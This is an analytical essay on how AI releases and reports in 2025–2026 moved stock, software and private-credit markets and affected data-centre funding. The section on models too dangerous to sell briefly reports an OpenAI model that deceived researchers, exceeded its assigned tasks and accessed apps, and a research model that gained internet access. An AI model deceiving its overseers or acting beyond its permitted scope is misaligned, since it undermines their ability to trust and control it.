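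Zhao estimates that the 733 companies most interested in AI gained roughly $200 billion. But this does little to fund new data centres, because a bank or retailer that expects cheaper AI has no reason to spend its gain on building them.

### Kimi K3, a strong model at an ordinary price

Moonshot released K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026, US time. The model has 2.8 trillion *parameters* (weights), about four times as many as R1. It came third on Artificial Analysis's broad index of model ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close for at least another six months.

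K3 surprised people with its quality. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on the day of release that the model was not the bargain people had come to expect from Chinese labs. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and less than a third of Fable 5's $50.

The price per token also flatters K3, because it uses a lot of tokens. To complete Artificial Analysis's tests it wrote about 130 million, roughly twice as many as the median model. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running the whole set of tests:

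| Model | Lab | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the full set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6.00 | $640 |

K3 cost 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol to run on the same tests, but it was the slowest model in the table, at less than half Sol's speed. A customer who mainly wanted cheap AI could already buy GLM-5.2 or Grok 4.5 for less than a third of K3's cost.

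### The same fall in the index, with different losers

Taboga measured price changes around each release, from the close of trading on the first date to the close on the last. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no listed shares, the table uses futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. Few people trade these, so their prices are a rough guide at best.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
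|---|---|---|
| **World shares** | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| **S&P 500** | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| **Nvidia** | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| **Anthropic (futures)** | not traded | −1.8% |
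| OpenAI (futures) | not traded | −5.0% |
| **Zhipu AI** | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

Taboga does not claim that the two models caused these changes. Both periods fell in an earnings season, when companies report their profits and share prices move for many reasons. In July 2026, chip shares were already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Other news could also have pushed prices up and hidden part of a model's effect, so Taboga does not treat the figures as upper limits either.

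The columns also cover different lengths of time. The first shows one day of trading, because 24 January 2025 was a Friday, and the second shows two. Much of the July fall came too early for K3 to have caused it. Nvidia fell 2.4% on Thursday 16 July, and AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026) didn't mention K3 but attributed that day's losses to weeks-old worries that AI shares had risen too far and that demand for chips might not last. South Korea's main index had dropped 6.4% that day, before Moonshot released the model.

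On Friday, the first full day of trading after the release, Nvidia fell another 2.2% and the S&P 500 fell 1%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Even that day had other bad news. *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) mentions overnight American attacks in Iran and a rise in the oil price, which revived fears of inflation. K3 probably accounts for less than half of Nvidia's 4.6% fall. (Gordon writes that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion, but a 4.6% fall could do that only if the company had been worth about $13 trillion.)

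K3's effect on other Chinese labs is much clearer. Shares in Zhipu AI (Z.ai) fell 28% on Friday, their biggest fall since listing, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026). Taboga's figure of 35.1% implies that they also lost about 10% on Thursday, when rumours of a new Moonshot model were already circulating. MiniMax fell 16% on Friday. A general worry about chips or oil would not have hit these two companies so much harder than the rest of the market.

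Taboga concludes that investors saw R1 as bad news for chipmakers, because labs might need far fewer chips to make and run AI, and K3 as bad news for other labs, because they seemed to have a new competitor selling very good models at the usual price. Zhipu had the most to lose, because its GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open-weight model until K3 appeared.

This is persuasive about Zhipu and MiniMax, but the table cannot show that cheap models leave rival labs unharmed. Both companies went public in January 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). If they had been listed a year earlier, their shares might have fallen after R1 too.

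Zhipu's share price also assumed enormous growth. Its shares had risen by more than 1,100%, and at times the company was worth over $127 billion, about 1,200 times its revenue of the year before. A price that high can fall by a third when investors become only slightly less optimistic. Goldman Sachs, quoted in The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*, thought investors doubted how long any Chinese lab could stay ahead.

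Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop strong models, yet their shares hardly fell. Taboga attributes this to the fact that customers buy a whole service, including software, computing capacity and a contract with somebody they can hold responsible, which large companies can provide even when a rival has a better model. This may be right, but AI models are also a small part of what these companies sell, so their shares would have held up even if K3 had badly damaged their AI business.

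Chip investors had little reason to treat K3 as a second R1, because a popular model this large should create demand for chips. Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the new design turns computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous model, K2, but it also recommends running K3 on clusters of at least 64 AI chips. The analyst Max Weinbach told Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, that K3 needs Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack.

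Yet shares of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, fell 7% that Friday after the company reported a 77% jump in quarterly operating profit, according to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). Perhaps some investors remembered January 2025 and sold without studying the new model, or perhaps they already wanted to sell and used K3 as a reason.

### What happened to demand

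OpenAI responded to R1 within days. It cut its prices twice and released o3-mini, a new reasoning model, on 31 January (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*). So customers of American labs soon benefited from the competition too.

The feared cut in chip orders did not come. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Meta's $65 billion plan was part of a much larger increase by the hyperscalers, which together spent more than $400 billion in 2025. On the day of the crash, Morningstar analyst Brian Colello had doubted that cloud companies would pause their plans, because they still could not get as many chips as they wanted. American technology shares soon resumed their rise as AI companies announced new investments, according to a Wall Street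 Journal article summarised in InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026).

Use of AI grew enormously over the same period. Taboga collected weekly figures from OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, trillion tokens | Share of the four US labs |
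|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use on OpenRouter rose 109-fold in eighteen months. The American labs kept almost all of their share in the first year after R1, then lost most of it in the first half of 2026. Even then, customers used 39 times as many tokens from these labs' closed models as in January 2025. OpenRouter became more popular during these months, so the figures overstate how fast AI use grew worldwide. Its customers are software developers who can switch models easily, and other customers probably switch more slowly.

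Taboga describes the outcome as the Jevons paradox in practice, but the figures do not show that lower prices raised the demand for chips. Models also became much better between 2025 and 2026, and developers built agents that use far more tokens for each task. Chip sales could have grown for those reasons even if cheaper tokens alone would have reduced them. The figures show only that demand grew fast enough to outweigh any loss from greater efficiency.

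The same thing happened on a small scale in the weeks after K3's release. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve more users. A few days after the release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which passed K3 to top the Artificial Analysis index.

### Whether investors were wrong about R1

It is tempting to conclude from Nvidia's later sales that the crash was a mistake. But a fall in price can be reasonable even if the danger behind it never arrives. Suppose that investors valued Nvidia at 100 before they heard of R1. Afterwards they thought there was one chance in four that efficient models would reduce its value to 32, and three chances in four that nothing would change. Nvidia would then be worth

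0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 100 = 83

which is a fall of 17%. Three times out of four the danger would pass, the shares would recover, and the fall would look foolish in hindsight.

Investors in January 2025 could not have known that the danger would pass. Nobody had a good estimate of how much more AI customers would buy at a lower price, and economists still disagree about it. The hyperscalers might also have decided to build less, and their shareholders might have welcomed it, as the rise in Meta's stock on the day of the crash suggests.

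Investors were probably responding to a real risk, but they reacted late and somewhat too strongly. They sold a week after R1's release and a month after DeepSeek had published its costs. Many seem to have compared the cost of one training run with an entire industry's budget. Nvidia's rebound on Tuesday also suggests that some investors had sold too much, since little new information about chip demand can have arrived overnight.

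### What the two episodes say about funding

The buildout lost no funding after R1. Spending rose, and borrowing for advanced computing was several times higher in 2026 than before R1. This is reassuring about cheap models, but R1 came at a time when funding was hard to disrupt. In early 2025 the hyperscalers could still pay for construction out of their own income, so a low share price had no direct effect on what they could build. Nvidia, which lost the most market value, was very profitable and did not need to sell new shares. R1 could have slowed construction mainly if the hyperscalers had concluded from it that they needed fewer chips, which they did not.

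The low prices also did not last long. A bad day in January hardly affects a company that has to raise money in June if investors have calmed down by then. Low prices cut off funding only if they last until companies need new money, or if they make lenders doubt that they will be repaid.

K3 arrived when more companies depended on lenders, and it could affect them in a different way. AI labs pay for data centres with revenue from customers, and cheaper rivals limit what the labs can charge. Gordon reports, for example, that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its spending on AI by moving more employees to Kimi and Zhipu's models. If many customers did the same, a lab could struggle to pay the rent it had promised, and lenders relying on that rent would have reason to worry even if total demand for AI kept growing. Up to May 2026, at least, Anthropic's revenue was growing far too quickly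 for this to be a problem.

Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, told Ji and Pedone that a second shock could have a bigger impact than DeepSeek's because the industry has built so much more since. A fall in prices would affect the hyperscalers that had to borrow every few months in 2026 much sooner than it would have in January 2025, particularly if it lasted through a whole season of bond sales.

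## Stronger models: losses for software firms, their lenders, and labs that cannot release

DeepSeek and Moonshot made investors worry about the companies that supply AI. A strong model can also hurt companies outside the buildout, because it may do cheaply what their customers now pay them for. Some of these companies owe money to private-credit funds, which also lend for data centres. An advance in AI could therefore indirectly reduce the money available for further advances.

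### The software sell-off of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, carry out tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, companies that sell software and information to those professions lost a large part of their value. The table combines figures from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* and *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (both 2026).

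| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database, news | 16%, a record |
| RELX | Legal and scientific data | 14% |
| London Stock Exchange Group | Financial data, exchanges | almost 13% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax information | about 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
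| Nvidia | AI chips | 2.8% |
| S&P 500 | Market index, for comparison | 0.84% |

The selling spread overnight to Asia, where shares in the Japanese software developers NEC, Fujitsu and Nomura Research fell between 8% and 11%. By Wednesday evening the S&P 500's software and services companies had fallen for six trading days in a row and lost about $830 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). J.P. Morgan's estimate of $2 trillion, quoted in Fortune (2026), presumably covers more companies or starts from an earlier peak.

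The plug-ins can't explain all of this. The six trading days ending on Wednesday began on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins. American software shares had fallen nearly 13% by Tuesday evening, but only about 4% on Tuesday itself. SAP, Europe's largest software company, had disappointed investors with its cloud forecast the week before and lost around $40 billion in value. RELX's shares had been falling for a year. The Law Gazette cites an analyst who points out that the big legal-data companies' share prices all peaked before July 2025.

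But the pattern of Tuesday's losses suggests that the plug-ins helped cause them. One of the plug-ins did legal work, and shares in legal publishers fell several times as far as the software index. As with Zhipu after Kimi K3, a general worry about technology shares would not explain why these companies fell so much further.

Most of them were still earning as much as before. Toby Ogg, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, told Reuters that investors were asking about growth far beyond the usual three-year forecasts, and that the industry was "being sentenced before trial". Doubts about distant growth can be enough to cause a large fall. Consider a software firm that earns $100 million a year. If investors expect its profits to grow 5% a year for ever and require a return of 10%, the firm is worth

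$100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $2 billion

If they lower the growth forecast to 3%, its value falls 29%, to about $1.43 billion, even though no customers have left.

It is harder to say whether investors were right to lower their forecasts. Many software companies charge for each person who uses a program, so they lose income if AI lets customers employ fewer people. Customers can also use AI to write their own programs. But Dan Ives, the analyst who later called the November selling panic-driven, told clients in a note quoted by Good that many companies would not put their data at risk by switching to AI so soon. Both could be true, because slow switching protects next year's profits but does little for profits in ten years, which make up much of the firm's value in the example.

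The stock market as a whole recovered quickly. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull*, reports that the S&P 500 was just below its record by Monday 9 February because most companies had earned more than analysts expected.

### One industry after another

In the following days investors looked for other businesses that AI might replace. iTiger's *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* reports that shares in the stockbrokers Charles Schwab, Raymond James and LPL fell more than 7% one day, and shares in the property-services firms CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle fell about 12% the next. Analysts at the investment bank KBW thought investors were selling shares in businesses with high fees and many employees. On 20 February Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which finds and fixes weaknesses in software, and shares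 in cybersecurity companies fell. Four days later Anthropic announced that Claude would work with products from FactSet, Salesforce and others, which made it look less certain that AI would replace them.

So much happened in one month that it is easy to find an AI release shortly before any fall in prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) takes a more careful approach, comparing three groups of companies around several pieces of AI news between January and March. The groups are eight vendors that maintain old computer systems, sixteen financial companies that rely on such systems, and seven other software or infrastructure firms. The clearest reaction came around 24 February and was sharpest among the vendors, whose income depends on these systems being slow and expensive to replace. This is consistent with investors distinguishing between business models. But the sample has only 31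 companies, and the reaction was uneven among them, so the paper presents the result as exploratory.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers far more news. It compares how the American shares most and least sensitive to AI performed around 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. After adjusting for movements of the whole market, it finds that the most sensitive shares did better by about 1.1 percentage points over the three trading days around a release. The difference was only about 0.3 points around 36 releases by less advanced developers.

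Averaging over 29 dates makes it less likely that unrelated news produced the gap. The gap also helps explain why Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 around releases, since gains and losses can cancel out within an index. However, it doesn't show that either group lost value, because the less sensitive shares may just have risen more slowly.

A shift of value towards AI companies should help the buildout, but it did not in February 2026, because investors also worried that the largest technology companies were spending too much. Fortune (2026) put their combined loss at nearly $1.5 trillion by the middle of the month. AI could destroy software companies and still not repay its own cost. If several labs compete closely, their customers could get most of the benefit, and neither the software companies nor the owners of data centres would earn much.

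### Lenders to software firms

Private-credit funds liked to lend to software firms because subscriptions bring in steady income. BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) finds that their loans to firms selling software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all the funds' loans.

Most private-credit funds disclose very little. The exception is *business development companies* (BDCs), American funds that lend to small and medium-sized firms and must publish every loan each quarter. They make about a fifth of all direct loans in the United States. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren found that BDCs had lent about $115 billion to software firms, about 21% of their lending (*AI disruption in private credit*, 2026).

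Less than 1% of those loans were behind on payments at the end of 2025, a smaller share than among the funds' other loans. A lender can be safe while shareholders lose a great deal. Suppose the firm in the earlier example owes $800 million at 9% interest. When its value drops from $2 billion to $1.43 billion, its shareholders lose almost half of their $1.2 billion. But the firm still earns $100 million a year, which covers the $72 million it owes in interest unless earnings fall by more than 28%. Even then, the trouble may stay hidden for a while, because some contracts let a borrower add interest to the debt instead of paying it.

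The firm faces greater difficulty when the loan falls due and it needs a new one. Its debt was 40% of its value and is now 56%, so a new lender may offer less or charge more. Yet Avalos and colleagues found that BDCs charged software firms about the same credit spread as other borrowers, and that spreads had been falling. Either the BDCs chose their software firms well, or competition among lenders had led them to charge too little for the risk.

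Signs of strain in private credit grew in 2026. Chronograph's *Exploring AI's Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending* reports that about 538 of some 5,000 companies in BDC portfolios showed signs of stress at the end of March, and that software firms were the largest group. The count includes loans that have only lost value, so few borrowers may have missed payments. Software firms may be the largest group partly because software is one of the funds' largest sectors. Defaults across private credit reached a record in April, according to *AI is boosting the stock market*, which attributes them to inflation and higher interest rates as well as AI. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the defaults AI caused.

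### Withdrawals, and the missing link to data centres

Investors reacted before the borrowers failed. *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications*, an ECB study by Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), describes a wave of withdrawal requests at American funds since the beginning of the year and connects it with worries about software loans and credit quality in general. Earlier bankruptcies at a car-parts maker and a car lender, unrelated to AI, had already made investors nervous.

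Only some funds allow withdrawals. Investors in a listed BDC can sell their shares to somebody else, but they can't take money out of the fund. Non-traded BDCs, which hold about a quarter of the software loans, do buy back their investors' shares, typically up to 5% of the fund every three months. Global Finance reports that the manager Blue Owl blocked withdrawals at one fund, and that investors asked for 14% of a $33 billion fund run by Cliffwater. Under a 5% limit, those investors would get a little over a third of what they asked for. The limit prevents a hurried sale of loans, but it also gives people a reason to ask early, before the queue gets longer, so a financial panic can start even in a fund that has suffered few losses.

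Losses might spread for two reasons. About 60% of BDC software lending goes to firms that borrow from at least seven BDCs, so one firm's failure would affect many portfolios at once. The ten largest lenders also hold more than half of the software loans. But Avalos and colleagues note that BDCs borrow much less than banks do and that most BDC loans are secured.

Cera and colleagues tested a very bad outcome for lenders in the euro area, in which 30% of software loans default and lenders lose 80% of each defaulted loan. At those rates, the American BDCs would lose about $28 billion, or 5% of their total assets, which would be painful but bearable for most funds. Direct losses were also manageable in the ECB's own exercise. Most of the damage there came from a fall in the wider market, largely because the ECB assumed that share prices would drop by 30%.

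Investor withdrawals could reduce a fund's lending to data centres, because money that it pays to departing investors is no longer available for new loans. But the funds with the most withdrawals mainly lend to smaller companies, and much of the private money for data centres comes from insurers and from funds that investors cannot leave early. Managers who no longer trust software firms also still have to lend to somebody, and a data centre with a hyperscaler as its tenant may look safer.

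So far the spillover is only hypothetical. The BIS and ECB economists call it possible but give no example of a data centre that lost its loan because of losses on software. New debt for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, many months after the withdrawals began. That total includes bonds and bank loans, so it could hide a small drop in private credit, but not a general loss of funding.

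### Citrini's scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay that extended the same reasoning to the whole economy. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, AI works as well as its supporters hope. Dismissed office workers cut their spending, so companies lose sales and replace more workers to protect their profits. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak, according to the summary in Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*. The damage then reaches lenders. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes people who had well-paid jobs struggling to repay their home loans, which threatens a $13 trillion mortgage market, and private credit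 beginning to break down.

On Monday the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell 821 points, or under 2%. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, also lists losses of 6.6% at the delivery company DoorDash, 9% at the private-credit manager KKR and nearly 13% at IBM. Citrini did not cause all of these losses. IBM maintains old computer systems for many customers, and shares in that business were under pressure the same week for other reasons. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that a self-published work of fiction had partly caused a market dip, perhaps for the first time.

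Many economists were unimpressed. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Paul Krugman compared the reaction with the 1938 radio play that convinced some Americans that Martians had landed. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, complained in Fortune (2026) that people judge the economy by what appears on their phones rather than by the data. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) sums up the most common objection, that rising productivity has historically made economies grow.

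This appeal to history does not settle the question, because earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work and AI might replace most kinds. Halperin's objection, that somebody must receive the income, is stronger. Suppose companies dismiss workers who earned $100 billion a year and spent $90 billion of it. The $100 billion now goes to the companies' shareholders and AI suppliers, who are richer and spend only $40 billion of it. Consumer spending falls by $50 billion, as Citrini feared, but saving rises by the same amount. If someone borrows that money to build something, total spending does not change.

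Lost wages would therefore cause Citrini's spiral only if savers also couldn't find enough worthwhile projects to invest in, and central banks and governments failed to make up the difference with lower interest rates or public money. That happened in the 1930s, for example, so the scenario is possible, but it is a much less likely result of good AI than the essay makes it seem. Lower prices would also help prevent it.

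The scenario also threatens the buildout less than it threatens homeowners, at least at first. If AI earns large profits and savers have too much money, data centres are an obvious place to invest it. They would lose funding if mortgage losses grew so large that banks and insurers had to cut lending of every kind.

### Models too dangerous to sell

A lab can also build a stronger model and earn nothing from it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and *alignment* (whether a model does what its developers intend), including tests of honesty. It tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they gave it.

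On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

There is no sign that any of these events moved markets. OpenAI had no listed shares, and the commercial damage was limited. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models a week before the cancellation. Customers therefore had something new to buy. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. The long decline in AI shares did begin in August, the month of the first pause, but it accelerated on 17 November, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a matter unrelated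 to AI safety.

A better test came on 24 November. Anthropic had gone public the week before, becoming the first leading AI lab with a stock price. At 5:45 a.m. New York time, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources described models inside both companies so powerful that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely.

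At 6:27 that day, before the stock exchange opened, Anthropic's shares were down 5.8% at $82.59, just below their IPO price of $83, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). They later fell to about $76, down about 13% since Monday.

The evidence does not support attributing the fall in Anthropic's shares to the Axios report. The shares had opened at $111.50 on 19 November and had already lost about a fifth of that by Monday evening. Reuters pointed to the wider technology sell-off and did not mention the report. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, suggests that the causes were a new rival backed by Nvidia and a warning from a well-known analyst. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell 8% on the same day. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*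 (2026) says only that the cause was not clear. Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, reports that Anthropic gained 1% on Wednesday while most cloud companies fell. If investors had just concluded that Anthropic could not sell its best work, they would probably have kept selling its shares.

Shareholders watch revenue much more closely. In early December Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled below its internal target (International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026)). Withholding a model could eventually lead to similar news. Delays are expensive because models have short commercial lives. If a model would bring in $2 billion a month for ten months before a better one replaced it, a two-month delay would cost $4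 billion, assuming rivals kept to their schedules. If the lab never released the model, it would lose all $20 billion and still owe rent on the data centres used to train it.

The loss would be smaller if every lab had to wait, because existing models would then stay competitive longer. The delay might even help a lab that already has many customers, but it would not help one whose lenders had counted on the next model to double its revenue.

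The problem could become much worse during a takeoff. Mills reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A lab that did so could still use them for its own research, so its models might improve faster than ever, and it would need more compute as they did. But its income would come only from older products. To keep building, it would have to persuade investors to pay for progress they could neither buy nor inspect.

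## Disappointing results: August 2025 and the sell-off of autumn 2026

An AI lab can disappoint investors with a model that is weaker than they expected (a *technical disappointment*) or with revenue below plan (a *commercial disappointment*). One can happen without the other. Customers may keep paying for a model that reviewers found dull, and a lab may solve famous problems in mathematics while its sales stay flat. Data-centre owners and their lenders care mainly about sales, because the lab pays its rent from them.

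### Why slower growth is so costly

Suppose a lab has revenue of $50 billion a year, and investors expect it to grow by 60% a year for three years, to about $205 billion. To meet that demand, the lab has signed contracts that will cost $102 billion in the third year, which would leave a profit of about the same size. If revenue grows by 50% a year instead, it reaches only $169 billion. The contracts still cost $102 billion, so the profit is about $66 billion, or 35% less than investors expected.

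An ordinary company with the same revenue might expect to grow 6% a year and grow only 5%, which is also a sixth less than planned. If its costs are half of its expected revenue too, its profit in the third year falls short of plan by less than 6%.

Three years of slower growth reduce the lab's revenue by 18%. Its profit falls about twice as much, by 35%, because of its fixed costs. Investors who value the lab at a fixed multiple of profit would therefore pay 35% less for its shares. In practice, a lab might get out of some contracts or rent out its spare capacity, but that would be hard if other labs were short of customers at the same time.

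### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using the model to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier models on most tests, but many users noticed little improvement. This was partly because the router, the software that sends hard questions to a slower and more careful version of the model, broke on the first day. As a result, GPT-5 often gave worse answers than it could have. OpenAI had also removed older models from ChatGPT, but after complaints it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

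Investors did not seem to mind, and the Nasdaq closed at a record the day after the release.

A week later, Altman told a group of journalists that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and compared the mood to the dot-com bubble. Most headlines were about the bubble, although in the same conversation he called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time and said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

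On 18 August, *Fortune* drew attention to *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, although companies had spent $30 billion to $40 billion on it.

The 95% figure is much weaker than it sounds. Challapally and colleagues relied on 52 interviews, 153 survey answers from managers at four conferences, and public information about some 300 AI projects. The figure refers to AI tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into regular use with a marked benefit. So the 95% includes many organisations that never tried one, and a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Far more organisations, nearly 40%, reported deploying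 a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

A tool counted as a success if its users or managers said it had clearly improved productivity or profit, but few companies can measure such gains within months. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends agents as the remedy.

On Tuesday 19 August the Nasdaq fell 1.5%. Nvidia lost 3.5%, and Palantir, a data-analysis company whose share price was very high relative to its profits, lost 9.4%. By Thursday the index was 2.4% below Monday's close. On Friday the head of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, hinted at lower interest rates, and the Nasdaq regained most of the loss that day. By early September it was at a record high again.

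Many commentators blamed Altman and the MIT report for the sell-off. The timing fits that explanation better than it fits the release of GPT-5, but investors were also nervous about Powell's speech, and the short-seller Citron Research had just attacked Palantir's valuation. August 2025 is therefore poor evidence that a weak model can cause a crash. At most, it suggests that investors reacted more to doubts about customers than to doubts about the technology, and that even this reaction was small.

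OpenAI's sales did not suffer for long, if at all. Singh and Hu (2026), in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, put its annualised revenue at $20 billion at the start of 2026, up from $6 billion in 2024. Annualised revenue is the revenue of a recent period, often one month, projected over a full year.

### October 2026 and OpenAI's missing $18 billion

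Nvidia's shares reached a record high on 6 October 2026, valuing the company at roughly $5.7 trillion. Two days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. The widely circulated figure had been $68 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026).

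The higher figure was very recent. Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's revenue was nearing $70 billion a year and that its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July.

OpenAI's apparent loss of $18 billion of sales in nine days came from a difference in accounting methods. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that if a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Investors wanted to compare the two labs, so somebody had recalculated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, traces the confusion to OpenAI's own investors.

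An earlier pair of figures supports this explanation. 鲍 reports in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* that OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of July was about $30 billion by its own method, while earlier reports had put it at about $40 billion. The higher figure was 1.33 times the lower one in July and 1.36 times in September. A collapse in sales would have changed the ratio much more.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, but its quarterly revenue also suggests that the lower September figure, $50 billion, is credible. The company told investors that annualised revenue had grown 77% during the third quarter, which implies a starting level of about $28 billion. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the whole quarter. That is $40 billion at an annual rate, about midway between $28 billion and $50 billion.

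The same adjustment matters much less for Anthropic. Singh and Hu report that sales through cloud companies made up half of its revenue in 2025, and that it pays those companies about 16% of those sales. If both figures still held in July 2026, its $65 billion of annualised revenue would be about $60 billion after these payments, still twice OpenAI's figure for that month.

Technology shares fell on the news. The Nasdaq lost 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August, although it had opened lower before the report appeared. Nvidia fell 2.9%, Oracle 5.5% and CoreWeave 8%.

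Whether this was reasonable depends on the company. Customers who reach OpenAI's models through a cloud company use as much compute as those who come directly, so the higher figure is a better guide to demand for chips. But OpenAI can pay rent only from money it receives, so the lower figure is more relevant to Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply it with data-centre capacity. Investors who had misunderstood the $68 billion learned that OpenAI's income was about a quarter lower than they had thought. The larger losses at Oracle and CoreWeave fit this reasoning, though Intel, which depends much less on OpenAI, also fell, by 5.3%.

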